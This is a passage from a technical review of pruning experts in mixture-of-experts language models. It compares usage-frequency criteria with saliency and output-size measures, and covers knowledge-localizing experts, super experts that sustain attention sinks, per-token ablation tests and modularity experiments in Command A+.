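Deleting a group of rarely used experts can affect nearly every token, even if no single expert in the group is important. DeepSeek-Coder has 26 layers with experts and selects six experts per token in each, for a total of 156 selections. If the least-used quarter of experts accounted for only 5% of these selections, deleting them would remove about eight of the average token's chosen experts.

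The paper also tests a second criterion on DeepSeek-Coder, the average size of an expert's output, which does almost exactly as well as frequency. With this criterion, the model scores 70.0 when three-quarters of the experts are kept and 60.6 when half are. Perhaps this model cannot lose any quarter of its experts without scoring much worse.

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues tested random removal in Mixtral, which the paper did not do. On school mathematics, deleting the two least-used experts per layer did more harm than deleting two at random. The usage counts came from the right domain, so mixed domains can't explain why the least-used experts mattered more than others. These experts are less rarely used than expert C, because Mixtral uses its experts fairly evenly.

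### Experts needed for a single fact

A domain can be much narrower than mathematics. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026), it is a single factual question, such as which species people first associate with making stone tools. Models often answer such a question correctly in some languages and wrongly in others, and the paper uses these inconsistencies to find experts that help the model recall the fact.

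Bandarkar and colleagues asked GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B questions in 12, 31 or 42 languages, depending on the dataset. For each question and language, they averaged each expert's gate weight over all tokens and subtracted the expert's usual average in that language. They then used a rank test to find experts with higher values in the languages where the model had answered correctly. They selected only experts for which this difference exceeded a minimum size, up to 25 per question.

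They also excluded two groups of experts to avoid those with a general role. The first group was the experts in the first and last few layers, which mostly handle the form of the text. The second was any expert that ranked among the top 1% by weight on more than 5% of a dataset's questions, which removed about 5% of all experts. The remaining experts were therefore not the ones that the router weighted most heavily across questions.

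To test their effect, all the experts selected for a question were switched off together, and the model was asked the question again. Switching off an expert means lowering its router score to the minimum in its layer, so that another expert runs instead.

| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with selected experts | 381 | 325 |
| Average number of experts switched off | 20.4 of 5,760 | 16.7 of 6,144 |
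| Correct answers lost, selected experts | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Correct answers lost, another question's experts | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Correct answers lost, random experts | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Switching off about 0.3% of the experts made the model lose a third to a half of its correct answers. GLM-4.5-Air could no longer answer 69 of the 381 questions correctly in any language. Switching off random sets of the same size mostly added noise. In GLM-4.5-Air, it turned 5.0% of correct answers into wrong ones and 3.9% of wrong answers into correct ones. Switching off another question's experts is a more important control, because those experts had passed the same tests. This did only slightly more harm than switching off random experts, so the selected experts seem to be specific to the question and not to factual recall in general.

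Neither control accounts for how much the experts were used on the question. In both models, a token uses only eight of the 128 experts in a layer, so many experts in a random set would hardly have run, and switching off an idle expert changes nothing. The selected experts had an unusually high gate weight on the question. A stricter control would switch off other experts with the same gate weight on the same question. Without it, some of the difference between 48.0% and 5.0% may reflect how much the switched-off experts were used.

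Bandarkar and colleagues also don't report usage frequencies, and excluding the top experts doesn't prove that the rest were rarely used. But most of the experts selected for one question were selected for no other, so a count over ordinary text would not reveal their role. They are extreme versions of expert B, because the router favours them when the relevant fact comes up, which almost never happens.

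The results apply to facts that the model recalls unreliably, since the method needs some wrong answers. Switching off the selected experts was much less effective for facts that the model had recalled correctly in more than 80% of the languages, possibly because such facts have several routes through the model. The wrong answers that became correct support this explanation, because they show that a model can sometimes reach an answer through experts that it did not originally use.

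### Counting within one prompt

These results suggest that usage frequency may fail only because engineers average it over text that has little to do with the current request. If so, counting usage within the request would identify the right experts.

*EAC-MoE* supports this for some models. Its method counts how often the router selects each expert within a single input and skips those that fall below a set fraction of an even share. Accuracy began to fall when this fraction reached 0.7 in Phi-3.5-MoE and DeepSeekMoE-16B, and 0.3 in Mixtral. An even share in Mixtral is 25% of tokens, so the experts skipped at that threshold had each been selected for fewer than 7.5% of the tokens in the input. Averaging over domains can't explain why Mixtral needed them, because the count covered only that input.

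The most detailed evidence on individual prompts comes from *KEEP* (Kleinegger and Alistarh, November 2026). They studied three recent models with 256 to 512 experts per layer, using 24 prompts from eight groups: mathematics, code, science, creative writing, and general knowledge in four languages. They measured an expert's importance by its saliency, which combines gate weight and output size as REAP does. The table shows the highest-ranked experts' share of the total saliency.

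| Experts ranked on | Top quarter of experts | Top half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| The individual prompt | 84–94% | 96–99% |
| All three prompts in its group | 79–91% | 94–98% |
| All 24 prompts | 64–82% | 88–95% |

Pooling prompts from different groups does considerably more harm than pooling prompts within a group, which does little. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the half of the experts that ranked highest on mathematics accounted for 93% of saliency on mathematics, 82% on code and 53% on creative writing. A random half would average 50%, so for creative writing the mathematics experts were barely better than a random choice. Like any score based on output size, saliency only predicts the effect of removing an expert.

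An engineer who wants to choose experts for each request faces a further problem, because the prompt and the answer use different ones. The quarter of experts with the highest saliency on the prompt shared only 57–59% of its members with the corresponding quarter for the answer. Kleinegger and Alistarh therefore learn a correction. Their method, also called KEEP, runs the prompt through the full model and records $r_p$, the share of selections that each expert in a layer received on prompt $p$. It multiplies these shares by a matrix $T$ to predict $s_p$, each expert's share of saliency in the answer. Before the model goes into use, they fit $T$ for each layer on sample prompts and answers by minimizing

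$$\sum_p \left\lVert \sqrt{s_p} - r_p T \right\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert T \rVert_F^2.$$

The square root reduces the influence of a few very large values, and the second term keeps the entries of $T$ small. The model then generates its answer using only the experts with the highest predictions.

Kleinegger and Alistarh compared KEEP with two methods that use a fixed set of experts, REAP and SlimWise. SlimWise processes the prompt with the full model and generates the answer with a REAP-pruned model. It is the fairer comparison, because KEEP also processes the prompt with the full model. On average over five tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming, KEEP retained at least 99% of the full models' accuracy with half the experts excluded, while SlimWise lost three to five points and REAP six to eight. With three-quarters excluded, KEEP lowered Qwen3.6's average from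 85.4 to 76.7 and the other two models' averages by only two to three points. REAP lost between 26 and almost 40 points, and SlimWise recovered at most about ten of them.

The intact model's counts on a prompt therefore contain a lot of information about which experts the answer will need. Kleinegger and Alistarh also tried using saliency on the prompt instead of frequency as the matrix's input, and the predictions were no better. But heavy use of one expert can raise the matrix's prediction for another that the prompt barely used, so KEEP does not rank experts by their own counts. When Kleinegger and Alistarh skipped the matrix and kept the experts that scored highest on the prompt, selecting by saliency worked better than selecting by frequency.

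Usage counts can be a poor guide to which experts to keep even when the calibration text matches the domain. When Markovic-Voronov and colleagues calibrated on Qwen3-30B's own correct solutions, frequency was still a far worse guide than REAP once most of the experts had to be removed. Both methods used the same text, so the gap must come from what each one measured.

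## Single experts whose removal disables a model

The experts in the previous section mattered for a subject, a language or a single fact. Some models also contain one or a few experts whose removal makes the model do badly on every kind of text. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, call these super experts.

### Extreme outputs in a few layers

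The last step inside an expert is the down-projection, a matrix that turns the expert's internal units into its output vector. For expert $e$ in layer $l$, Su and colleagues recorded $a_{l,e}$, the largest absolute value of any entry in that output over a text sample. A super expert meets three conditions:

$$a_{l,e} > P_{99.5}, \qquad a_{l,e} > \tfrac{1}{10}\,a_{\max}, \qquad l \in L.$$

Here $P_{99.5}$ is the 99.5th percentile over all experts, $a_{\max}$ is the largest value in the model, and $L$ is the set of layers in which massive activations form. Massive activations are a few entries in the residual stream that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest, in some cases 100,000 times larger.

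Qwen3-30B-A3B has three super experts among 6,144, and Mixtral 8x7B has one among 256. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two and DeepSeek-R1 has ten. The exact cut-off hardly matters in the smaller models. In Qwen3, the three largest values are 744, 540 and 430, and the next is 63.5. In Mixtral, the largest is 5,600 and the next is 302.

Su and colleagues found the same experts whether they used English web text, Chinese exam questions, mathematics, code, or legal and medical documents. Further training of the base models did not change the list. Someone who measures output size can therefore find these experts even with a calibration set from the wrong domain, though with such a set they might miss an expert that specialises in code.

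### What happens without them

Su and colleagues measured the effect of removal by skipping the super experts whenever the router selected them, without running other experts in their place. As controls, they skipped the same number of random experts, chosen either from the whole model or only from the layers that contain the super experts. The first three rows below show averages over nine general tests, with five random draws for each control. The last two rows show averages over five reasoning and programming tests.

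| Model | Super experts skipped | Intact | Without super experts | Without random experts | Without random experts from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 70.22 | 55.00 | 70.36 | 70.21 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 60.27 | 43.90 | 60.30 | 60.18 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 | 67.84 | 49.38 | 67.82 | 67.68 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with step-by-step reasoning | 3 | 69.37 | 4.02 | 69.33 | 68.97 |
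| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 75.64 | 1.81 | 75.53 | 75.51 |

Removing one particular expert lowered Mixtral's score by 18 points, while removing a random one barely changed it. The same-layer control rules out the possibility that the layer is fragile and that removing any of its experts would cause a similar drop. This control is especially informative in Mixtral because the layer contains only seven other experts.

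The damage depends heavily on the test. Without its three super experts, Qwen3 kept 78% of its average score on the general tests, which are mostly multiple-choice, but only 6% on the reasoning tests. On competition mathematics, both reasoning models repeated the same phrases in nearly every reply until they reached the length limit.

Perplexity can understate this kind of failure. It rose from 8.70 to 59.86 in Qwen3 but only from 3.33 to 5.18 in DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 could no longer solve any problems on three of its five tests. DeepSeek-R1's rise equals 0.44 nats, slightly less than Mixtral's 0.48.

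However, the DeepSeek-R1 result is weak evidence about rarely used experts, because five of the model's ten super experts are shared experts, which process every token. A random draw from layers with 256 routed experts and one shared expert will almost always pick routed ones, so the control doesn't separate the effect of removing super experts from that of removing shared experts. Skipping five ordinary shared experts would have been a better comparison.

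Extreme output is also not enough to make an expert important. Some experts in the final layers produce very large values, but the definition excludes them because massive activations have already formed by then. When Su and colleagues removed three of these experts from Qwen3's last layer, perplexity went from 8.70 to 8.71.

### From one token to every later token

Attention explains such large effects. Each attention head, one of several units that work in parallel, assigns weights to the current token and the earlier ones. A softmax makes these weights add up to one, even when the head has nothing useful to retrieve. Trained models often put this spare weight on the first token, from which the head copies very little. Researchers call a token that receives spare weight an attention sink.

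In Qwen3, the first token becomes a sink in four steps:

1. In layers 1, 2 and 3 (counting from zero), the router gives the first token an exceptionally high score for one expert per layer: numbers 68, 92 and 82 respectively. For other tokens, it spreads its scores more evenly.
2. Each of these experts adds a very large value to the same entry of the token's representation, number 940 of 2,048. The value then persists in the residual stream.
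3. Before each attention part, a normalisation step divides the representation by its overall size. The huge entry shrinks all the others, so the first token looks nearly the same whatever the text is about.
4. Heads in later layers give most of their weight to this distinctive token.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) similarly attributes the massive activations in transformers generally to a few early feed-forward blocks. Models without separate experts can be just as fragile. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that deleting a single parameter can raise perplexity a thousandfold. Su and colleagues then located one such parameter in each of Qwen3's three super experts, and removing just those three parameters made the model produce repetitive text.

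The removals support most of this chain. Removing the super experts eliminated the massive activations and reduced attention on the first token by about 90% in the later layers. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, found the same three experts in a newer version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They erased only the extreme entry from expert 68's output, and only at the first three positions of each text. Attention to the sink fell by two-thirds from layer 3 onwards. A random change of the same size had much less effect.

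An expert can therefore affect how the model processes every later token by processing a single one. But that experiment measured attention, so it doesn't show how much of the drop in test scores comes from those three positions. The link between massive activations and sinks may also vary between models. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) compared three models without experts and concluded that which one causes the other depends on the architecture.

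### How often the router selects them

Su and colleagues report router scores but no usage frequencies. Aleksandrov and colleagues report how often the router selected these experts on 500 online comments that the model had to label as toxic, threatening and so on. Qwen3's three super experts each received between 0.1 and 1.3 times an even share of the tokens (6.3% in this model), or about 0.6% to 8%. They ranked in the middle or at the bottom of their layers by usage.

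The sequences averaged 153 tokens. An expert that ran on one token per sequence would have a frequency of 0.65%, close to the bottom of that range. In calibration sequences of 2,048 tokens, its frequency would be 0.05%, even though removing it would harm the model just as much.

The approximation $C_i \approx f_i e_i$ would also fail for such an expert, because it ignores effects on tokens that don't use the expert. Suppose an expert runs only on the first of 2,048 tokens, and removing it raises the loss by 0.5 nats on every later token. Its total effect is then about 0.5 nats. Its effect per use includes only the prediction made at the first token, where even an increase of 10 nats would add only about 0.005 nats to the total. Unlike experts B and C, which had low frequencies but high effects per use, this expert could be low on both and still be the most important in the model.

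Real super experts are less extreme, since Qwen3's router also sends them other tokens. They show that an expert can be important because of its effect on very few tokens. But three experts out of 6,144 are too few to show that rarely used experts are usually important.

### Whether frequency pruning fails because it deletes them

If super experts are rarely used, pruning by frequency may delete them, which would explain why it sometimes makes large models collapse suddenly. Aleksandrov and colleagues tested this on the comment-labelling task, using the original Qwen3 and seven versions they had adapted to the task without changing its weights. One version had a rewritten instruction. The other six had learned vectors, which act like extra tokens, either at the input or in every attention layer.

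For each version, they counted usage on the 500 comments and blocked the least-used half or three-quarters of the experts in every layer, so the router had to choose among the rest. The least-used half had received 2–12% of the selections.

In five of the 16 pruned models, blocking the least-used experts removed all three super experts, and none of these models gave a readable answer to any of 2,000 comments. Of the other 11, nine still gave almost entirely readable answers. The remaining two were pruned from the same version, and each had lost two super experts.

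This comparison alone is weak evidence, because four of the five models that lost all three super experts also lost three-quarters of their experts. The researchers therefore repeated the pruning for the two versions that had collapsed with only half of the experts blocked, this time sparing the super experts and blocking the same number of others instead. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a model that gives no readable answers scores 0.33, because about a third of the comments have no label.

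| Adapted version of Qwen3 | Intact | Least-used half blocked | Same number blocked, super experts spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 learned vectors at the input | 0.816 | 0.330 | 0.803 |
| 500 learned vectors in every layer | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0.768 |

Sparing two experts in one version and three in the other restored every readable answer. So frequency pruning failed in these two cases because it deleted super experts. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the failure of frequency pruning on DeepSeek-V2-Lite to a single super expert.

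Neither study covers Kimi-K2 or Qwen3-Coder-480B, the two models that collapsed most severely in Lasby and colleagues' tests, so the explanation is still a hypothesis for them. REAP's much better results would fit the hypothesis, because one very large output can raise an expert's average enough to prevent its removal.

The removal of super experts is unlikely to explain every collapse. In Markovic-Voronov and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-30B solved no programming problems in any of three runs that each removed a random quarter of its experts. Each run had a 42% chance of leaving all three super experts in place, so there is an 81% chance that the model kept all three in at least one of these failed runs.

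Super experts probably don't explain Lu and colleagues' results on Mixtral either. Without its super expert, Mixtral averaged 49.6 on the seven general tests that both studies used. After losing the two least-used experts in every layer, Lu and colleagues' model averaged 60.8 on those seven tests and one other. If the super expert had been among the 64 removed, the score should have been much lower, so choosing experts by their usage on web text seems to have kept it in the model. Removing the super expert could still explain Markovic-Voronov and colleagues' result on a mathematics test, where Mixtral lost most of its score after the two least-used experts per layer were removed. Usage counts on mathematics could rank the super expert differently, but those results don't include its frequency.

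### Models that can do without them

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has two experts that meet the definition, with output values of up to 54,272. Its router sends each of them 36–38% of tokens, about three times an even share. But when Aleksandrov and colleagues removed both, the unadapted model labelled comments no worse. Among the adapted versions, the largest drop was from 0.784 to 0.726.

The likely reason is that every attention head in gpt-oss can assign spare attention to a learned extra slot that contains no information, so it doesn't need a real token, such as the first one, to absorb it. After the removal, attention on the first token fell from 12.5% to 1.1% in the layers that had used it most. Almost half of the lost attention went to the extra slot and the rest to other tokens. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey of the subject, MiMo-V2-Flash has a similar mechanism,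 and the developers of LongCat-Flash added training penalties that suppress massive activations. Such models may not have a super expert whose removal disables them.

Even in Qwen3, the experts' weights alone do not determine how much the model depends on them. One set of 500 learned vectors in every layer reduced the super experts' largest outputs from several hundred to below 1, and the attention sink disappeared. Removing the three experts then lowered the labelling score only from 0.807 to 0.803. However, the vectors made the model much worse outside the labelling task, raising perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7 to 275. Two more sets, trained the same way from different random starting points, left all three super experts active.

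## Frequently used experts that can be removed at little cost

Each of the two super experts in gpt-oss-20b processes more than a third of all tokens, yet removing them did not make the unadapted model worse at labelling comments. Pruning by frequency tends to keep such experts. In every version of the model that Aleksandrov and colleagues adapted to the task, one of the two received 3.5 to 7.3 times an even share of the tokens, so frequency pruning never removed both.

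A frequently used expert can be dispensable if other experts produce much the same output, or if later layers make little use of what it adds. It may also output nearly the same vector for every token, in which case a stored copy of that vector can replace the expert.

### Comparing two experts at the same token

Engmann and colleagues tested whether common pruning statistics predict the harm from removing an expert at a particular token. They used OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whose routers select eight of 64, four of 60 and six of 64 experts, respectively. They chose five layers in each model, spread from the first layer with experts to the last.

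They first calculated four statistics for every expert on the WikiText-2 test set. These were usage frequency, mean gate weight when active, activation norm, and the standard deviation of the expert's outputs. Each combination of statistic and layer then had its own test, making 20 tests per model and 60 in all. A test repeated the following steps at 200 token positions:

1. List the experts that the router selected at this position, leaving out shared experts.
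2. Set the output of the expert with the highest value of the statistic to zero, and record the change in loss.
3. Restore that expert and do the same with the one that has the lowest value.
4. Subtract the second change from the first.

If the statistic identifies important experts, the difference should be positive on average. Cohen's *d* gives this average as a multiple of the standard deviation of the 200 differences. A result counted as a success only if a paired t-test gave *p* < 0.0025 (0.05 divided by the 20 tests per model) and a Wilcoxon test, which uses ranks and so depends less on extreme values, confirmed it.

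None of the 60 tests succeeded. As a control, Engmann and colleagues ranked the experts by their gate weights at the token in question, which an engineer can't know before running the model on that text. This gave 15 more tests, with a threshold of 0.01. One of them, in OLMoE's last layer, passed the corrected t-test (*d* = 0.231, *p* = 0.0013).

The table summarizes the 15 tests for each statistic. The averages are calculated from the individual results.

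| Experts ranked by | Range of *d* | Positive results, of 15 | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage frequency | −0.13 to 0.16 | 10 | 0.03 |
| Mean gate weight when active | −0.10 to 0.13 | 8 | 0.01 |
| Activation norm | −0.10 to 0.16 | 14 | 0.06 |
| Standard deviation of outputs | −0.10 to 0.22 | 12 | 0.06 |
| Gate weight at this token (control) | −0.11 to 0.23 | 13 | 0.08 |

The results look more like small effects of output size than like no effects, although Engmann and colleagues conclude that no statistic predicts an expert's importance at individual tokens and describe the signs of the results as inconsistent. Of the 60 results, 44 are positive, when about 30 would be if there were no effects. Each *d* has a standard error of about 0.07, so an average of 15 has a standard error of about 0.02 if the tests are independent. The averages for the two statistics based on outputs are then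 about three standard errors above zero, and the average for usage frequency is less than two. The tests may not be independent, because several layers may have used the same token positions, and that would weaken this evidence. The pattern also agrees with the pruning results for many-expert models, where adding output size to a usage count often helped greatly.

The successful control in OLMoE is also less distinctive than it seems. Its Wilcoxon test gave *p* = 0.019, which misses the control's corrected threshold of 0.01. Engmann and colleagues dismissed a result in Qwen's last layer as noise because its Wilcoxon test gave *p* = 0.036, even though the test on the standard deviation of outputs gave *d* = 0.222 and *p* = 0.002.

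With 200 positions per test, the 95% interval extends about 0.14 on either side of each *d*. A true effect would have to be about 0.27 to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected t-test, and no effect measured in the study was that large. Engmann and colleagues acknowledge the wide intervals and don't claim that the effects are exactly zero.

### What equal harm per use would mean for pruning

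Even if usage frequency were unrelated to the harm measured in these tests, engineers could not safely delete the most-used experts. Each test compares two experts that are active at the same token, so it measures harm per use. If removing any expert did the same harm per use, ranking experts by frequency would also rank them by total harm.

The tests also include few rarely used experts. An expert that processes 0.5% of tokens would be active at about one of 200 positions. Experts that mostly process code or other languages would hardly appear either, because all the text came from English Wikipedia.

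Engmann and colleagues say that their result does not show that pruning by such statistics fails in practice. They also leave open whether the statistics work better in Mixtral and Switch-style models, which they consider less redundant than the three models they tested.

Removing an expert for the whole text comes closer to measuring its total effect than removing it at one position. *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) used this method and reports that gate weights and token counts can be seriously misaligned with the resulting loss. Expert weights, activations and gradients also correlated only weakly with that loss. Some frequently used experts therefore matter less than their counts suggest, although counts may still correlate usefully with loss across all experts.

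*Ban&Pick* (2025) found similarly uneven effects when adding experts instead of removing them. It took the three most frequently selected experts in each layer and made the model use one of them in addition to those the router had chosen. A few of these experts improved accuracy on WinoGrande, and using three of them together raised it from 71.67% to 74.39%. Most of the others had negligible or noisy effects. *Ban&Pick* selected the best experts by their WinoGrande scores, so the gain is probably inflated. An expert that doesn't help when added may still be necessary where the router chose it.

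### Removing seven of a token's eight experts

To explain why pruning by usage statistics often seems to work, Engmann and colleagues removed more experts from OLMoE at one token position and one layer at a time, starting with the expert that had the highest gate weight and continuing until only one of the eight was left. The table gives the average increase in loss, in nats, over 500 positions.

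| Layer | 1 expert off | 2 experts off | 4 experts off | 7 experts off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 15 (last) | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.290 | 0.431 |

Switching off the seven highest-weighted experts raised the loss by at most 0.083 nats (about 9% in perplexity) in the five earlier layers, but by 0.431 nats (54%) in the last layer. Engmann and colleagues infer that the earlier layers are so redundant that most ways of choosing which experts to remove are interchangeable. On this view, pruning by usage works because almost any selection would work, not because it finds the dispensable experts.

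The effect on individual tokens can be much larger than the average, even in the earlier layers. With seven experts off, the median increase in loss was below 0.02 nats in every layer, including the last. But at the worst 5% of positions, the loss rose by at least 0.43 nats in layer 0, 0.71 in layer 9 and 2.63 in layer 15. An increase of 0.71 nats halves the probability of the correct next token, and one of 2.63 cuts it by 93%.

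The averages may be small because the whole layer contributes little at most positions, rather than because its experts are redundant. The loss rose only slightly when one expert of eight was still running, and that was the expert with the lowest gate weight. If redundancy were the explanation, the loss should have risen sharply, because almost no experts were left to make up for the missing ones. Removing a single expert moved the residual stream by an average of 0.0041 in layer 0 and 0.1697 in layer 15, about 41 times as far.

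Later layers may also ignore or correct part of what an expert adds. Displacement increased similarly in Qwen1.5-MoE, from 0.011 in the first layer to 0.440 in the last, but its late layers didn't show OLMoE's pattern. In both models, experts with higher gate weights tended to move the residual stream further, so gate weights did reflect the size of experts' contributions. In Qwen, from layer 6 onwards, larger displacements correlated only moderately with larger effects on the model's final scores (0.28 to 0.39). In OLMoE, that correlation became strong only in the last layer.

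This experiment ranked experts by their gate weights at a single token. An expert can have a high weight there but rarely be used overall, so the results don't directly show that frequently used experts are dispensable.

### Whether any selection would do

Pruning deletes experts in every layer and for every token, so the small increases in loss from single layers can add up. If each of OLMoE's 16 layers added 0.05 nats, perplexity would more than double. Removing several experts together can also do more damage than the sum of removing each one alone. If three experts have equal weights and output 10, 10 and 1, the layer outputs 7. Removing either 10 without replacement changes the output by 1.5, but removing both changes it by 6. Song and Zheng derive the general formula, in which the effects of several deletions may reinforce or cancel one another.

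*You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) reduced the number of experts selected per token in all layers of nine models at once, always dropping those with the lowest gate weights. With two-thirds of the usual number, the models kept 98.8% of their performance on average. With three experts instead of eight, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept 73.6% of its performance on mathematics and code, and with two it kept 13.5%. The OLMoE experiment did far less damage, even though it removed the highest-weighted experts, because it affected only one layer and one position.

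Ali and colleagues test more directly whether selection rules are interchangeable. They removed half of the experts in every layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and a later release of OLMoE, using four rules. The two not yet described are MoNE's rule, which combines gate weight with how much an expert's output varies, and SGE, which adds up the squared size of each weighted output. The scores are averages over nine multiple-choice tests, on which random guessing would score about 40.5.

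| Experts removed by | OLMoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| (intact model) | 66.8 | 67.2 |
| Usage frequency | 43.9 | 60.6 |
| REAP | 49.0 | 60.5 |
| MoNE's rule | 51.5 | 61.2 |
| SGE | 53.1 | 61.7 |

The choice of pruning rule matters a great deal in OLMoE. Pruning by usage frequency left the model close to guessing, 7.6 points below its score under MoNE's rule, although 82% of the experts removed were the same under both rules. The whole difference therefore comes from about 93 of the 512 deleted experts.

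The DeepSeek results fit the idea that pruning rules are interchangeable better, since all four scores lie within 1.3 points. But Ali and colleagues had to exempt one super expert from frequency pruning because the model collapsed without it. The rules also removed mostly the same experts, sharing 82–88% of their choices with MoNE's rule. Their similar scores therefore don't show that any half of the experts could be removed with similar results.

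Results from larger models contradict the idea more clearly. Qwen3-30B-A3B could still write working programs without the least-used quarter of its experts, but not without a random quarter. Choosing experts by usage must have picked out dispensable ones, or at least avoided indispensable ones. The OLMoE result may hold for removing single experts from early layers, but it doesn't explain why pruning whole models by usage sometimes works.

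### Groups of experts in Command A+

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested whether the experts that a model's router favours for a subject or language form a separate module, meaning that the model needs them for that purpose and little else. They removed groups of experts from Command A+, a Cohere model with 218 billion parameters. Its router selects eight of 128 experts per layer, and one shared expert processes every token.

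They defined six families of experts, for mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. Each family contained the 16 experts with the highest lift, a measure of how strongly the router favours an expert for one kind of text in particular. They pre-registered the families before removing any experts, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

To remove a family, they set its router scores to minus infinity in every layer, and other experts ran instead. A family counted as a module if it met two conditions:

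- Removing it did more damage to its own kind of text than removing 16 random experts. The threshold was the average of about ten random draws plus two standard deviations.
- The largest damage to any other kind of text was at most a third of the damage to its own.

Salomone and colleagues applied these conditions first to the measured values and then, more strictly, to the unfavourable ends of the 95% intervals. The table gives increases in loss in nats. For languages, the loss is on Wikipedia articles not used to choose the families.

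| Family removed | Increase on its own text | Threshold from random experts | Largest increase elsewhere | Module by measured values | Module by the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | yes | yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | yes, by 0.002 | no |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | no | no |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | yes | no |
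| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | no, by 0.009 | no |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | no | no |

Only the Arabic family passed both versions of the test. Removing it raised perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49 and did much less damage to other languages. The main runs used the model compressed to 4 bits, but the Arabic result was almost identical at full precision (1.81 nats). The Spanish family had only barely passed by measured values, and it narrowly failed at full precision.

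The other verdicts depended on how Salomone and colleagues measured the damage. They used four measures: accuracy on tasks, the loss on the text of a problem, the loss on its correct solution, and the loss on text in each language. They also compared two sources of text for the languages:

- **Spanish** looked like a module on a set of translated passages, but on Wikipedia its removal also damaged Arabic. The two families share only two of their 16 experts.
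- **Mathematics** looked selective when measured by the loss on correct solutions. In terms of accuracy, its removal cost 0.16 on mathematics problems and 0.11 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam test. Those figures correspond to four of 25 problems and about nine of 80 questions.
- **Code** experts had no measurable effect on 60 programming tasks. But their removal raised the loss on the text of programming problems by 1.29 nats and on mathematics problems by 0.62.

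The code result shows why one unchanged score is not enough to call an expert dispensable. The model clearly used those experts to process code, and 60 tasks in a single run are too few to rule out a small loss in accuracy.

The families may also be poorly defined. Salomone and colleagues appear to remove the experts with the same 16 numbers in every layer, since they name the two experts shared by Spanish and Arabic only as 30 and 86. But expert 30 in one layer has no special connection with expert 30 in the next, so choosing a separate set in each layer might have produced more selective families.

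As a check, applying the same routing analysis to Qwen3-30B-A3B reproduced the separation between language and task experts reported in earlier work. Expert sets for different languages overlapped by 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, while language and task sets overlapped by 0.19. The corresponding figures for Command A+ were 0.49 and 0.40, so its router separates the groups much less clearly. This check measured only which experts the router favoured, not the effects of removing them.

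### The most widely shared experts

Salomone and colleagues also removed the experts that the router used most widely across all kinds of text. Masking up to 32 of these 128 experts lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro by about 0.11, with no sudden drop. They call this group "causally redundant" and conclude that how much weight the router gives an expert does not predict the expert's importance.

This is the study's most direct evidence about frequently used experts, but it is weak. The score comes from a single run on 80 questions, so a loss of 0.11 is about nine questions, and each score has a standard error of roughly 0.05. More importantly, the paper reports no matched control in which 32 random experts were removed, so the result does not show whether removing the widely shared experts did less harm than removing others would have. The loss of 11 percentage points is also not negligible.

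Removing the 16 specialised mathematics experts lowered the MMLU-Pro score by about 0.11, about as much as removing the 32 widely shared ones. The comparison is rough, but if it held up on more questions, it would support the idea that broad use doesn't make an expert especially important.

The results for the expert families partly contradict the paper's conclusion about routing. Removing any family except the general-reasoning one damaged performance on that family's own text by more than the random threshold, and Salomone and colleagues acknowledge that higher lift was loosely associated with larger effects. An expert's use on one kind of text relative to others was therefore informative about its importance for that text, but did not predict whether it also mattered for other text.

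### Replacing an expert with a constant vector

An expert's output can be large and frequently used without depending much on the token. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MoNE*, exploit this possibility. (They are a different group from Zhang, Liu and colleagues, who pruned Mixtral.) Their method replaces some experts with constant vectors, which they call novices. The router continues to select the replaced experts and assign gate weights to them, so the layer computes

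$$h = u + \sum_{\substack{i \in T(u)\\ i\ \text{kept}}} g_i(u)\,E_i(u) + \sum_{\substack{i \in T(u)\\ i\ \text{replaced}}} g_i(u)\,\mu_i,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average output of expert $i$ over the calibration tokens that used it. This average is the constant with the smallest mean squared distance from the expert's actual outputs. Storing it takes one vector instead of several large matrices.

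Suppose an expert processes 40% of tokens and its output is always within 0.1 of a fixed vector of length 10. Usage frequency, activation norm and REAP would probably all rank it highly. Yet replacing it with that fixed vector would change the layer's output by at most 0.1 times the gate weight, however often the router selected it. Deleting it could do much more harm, because the layer would lose a vector of length 10. Such an expert may therefore have a large causal contribution, as measured by removal, even though the model doesn't need its parameters.

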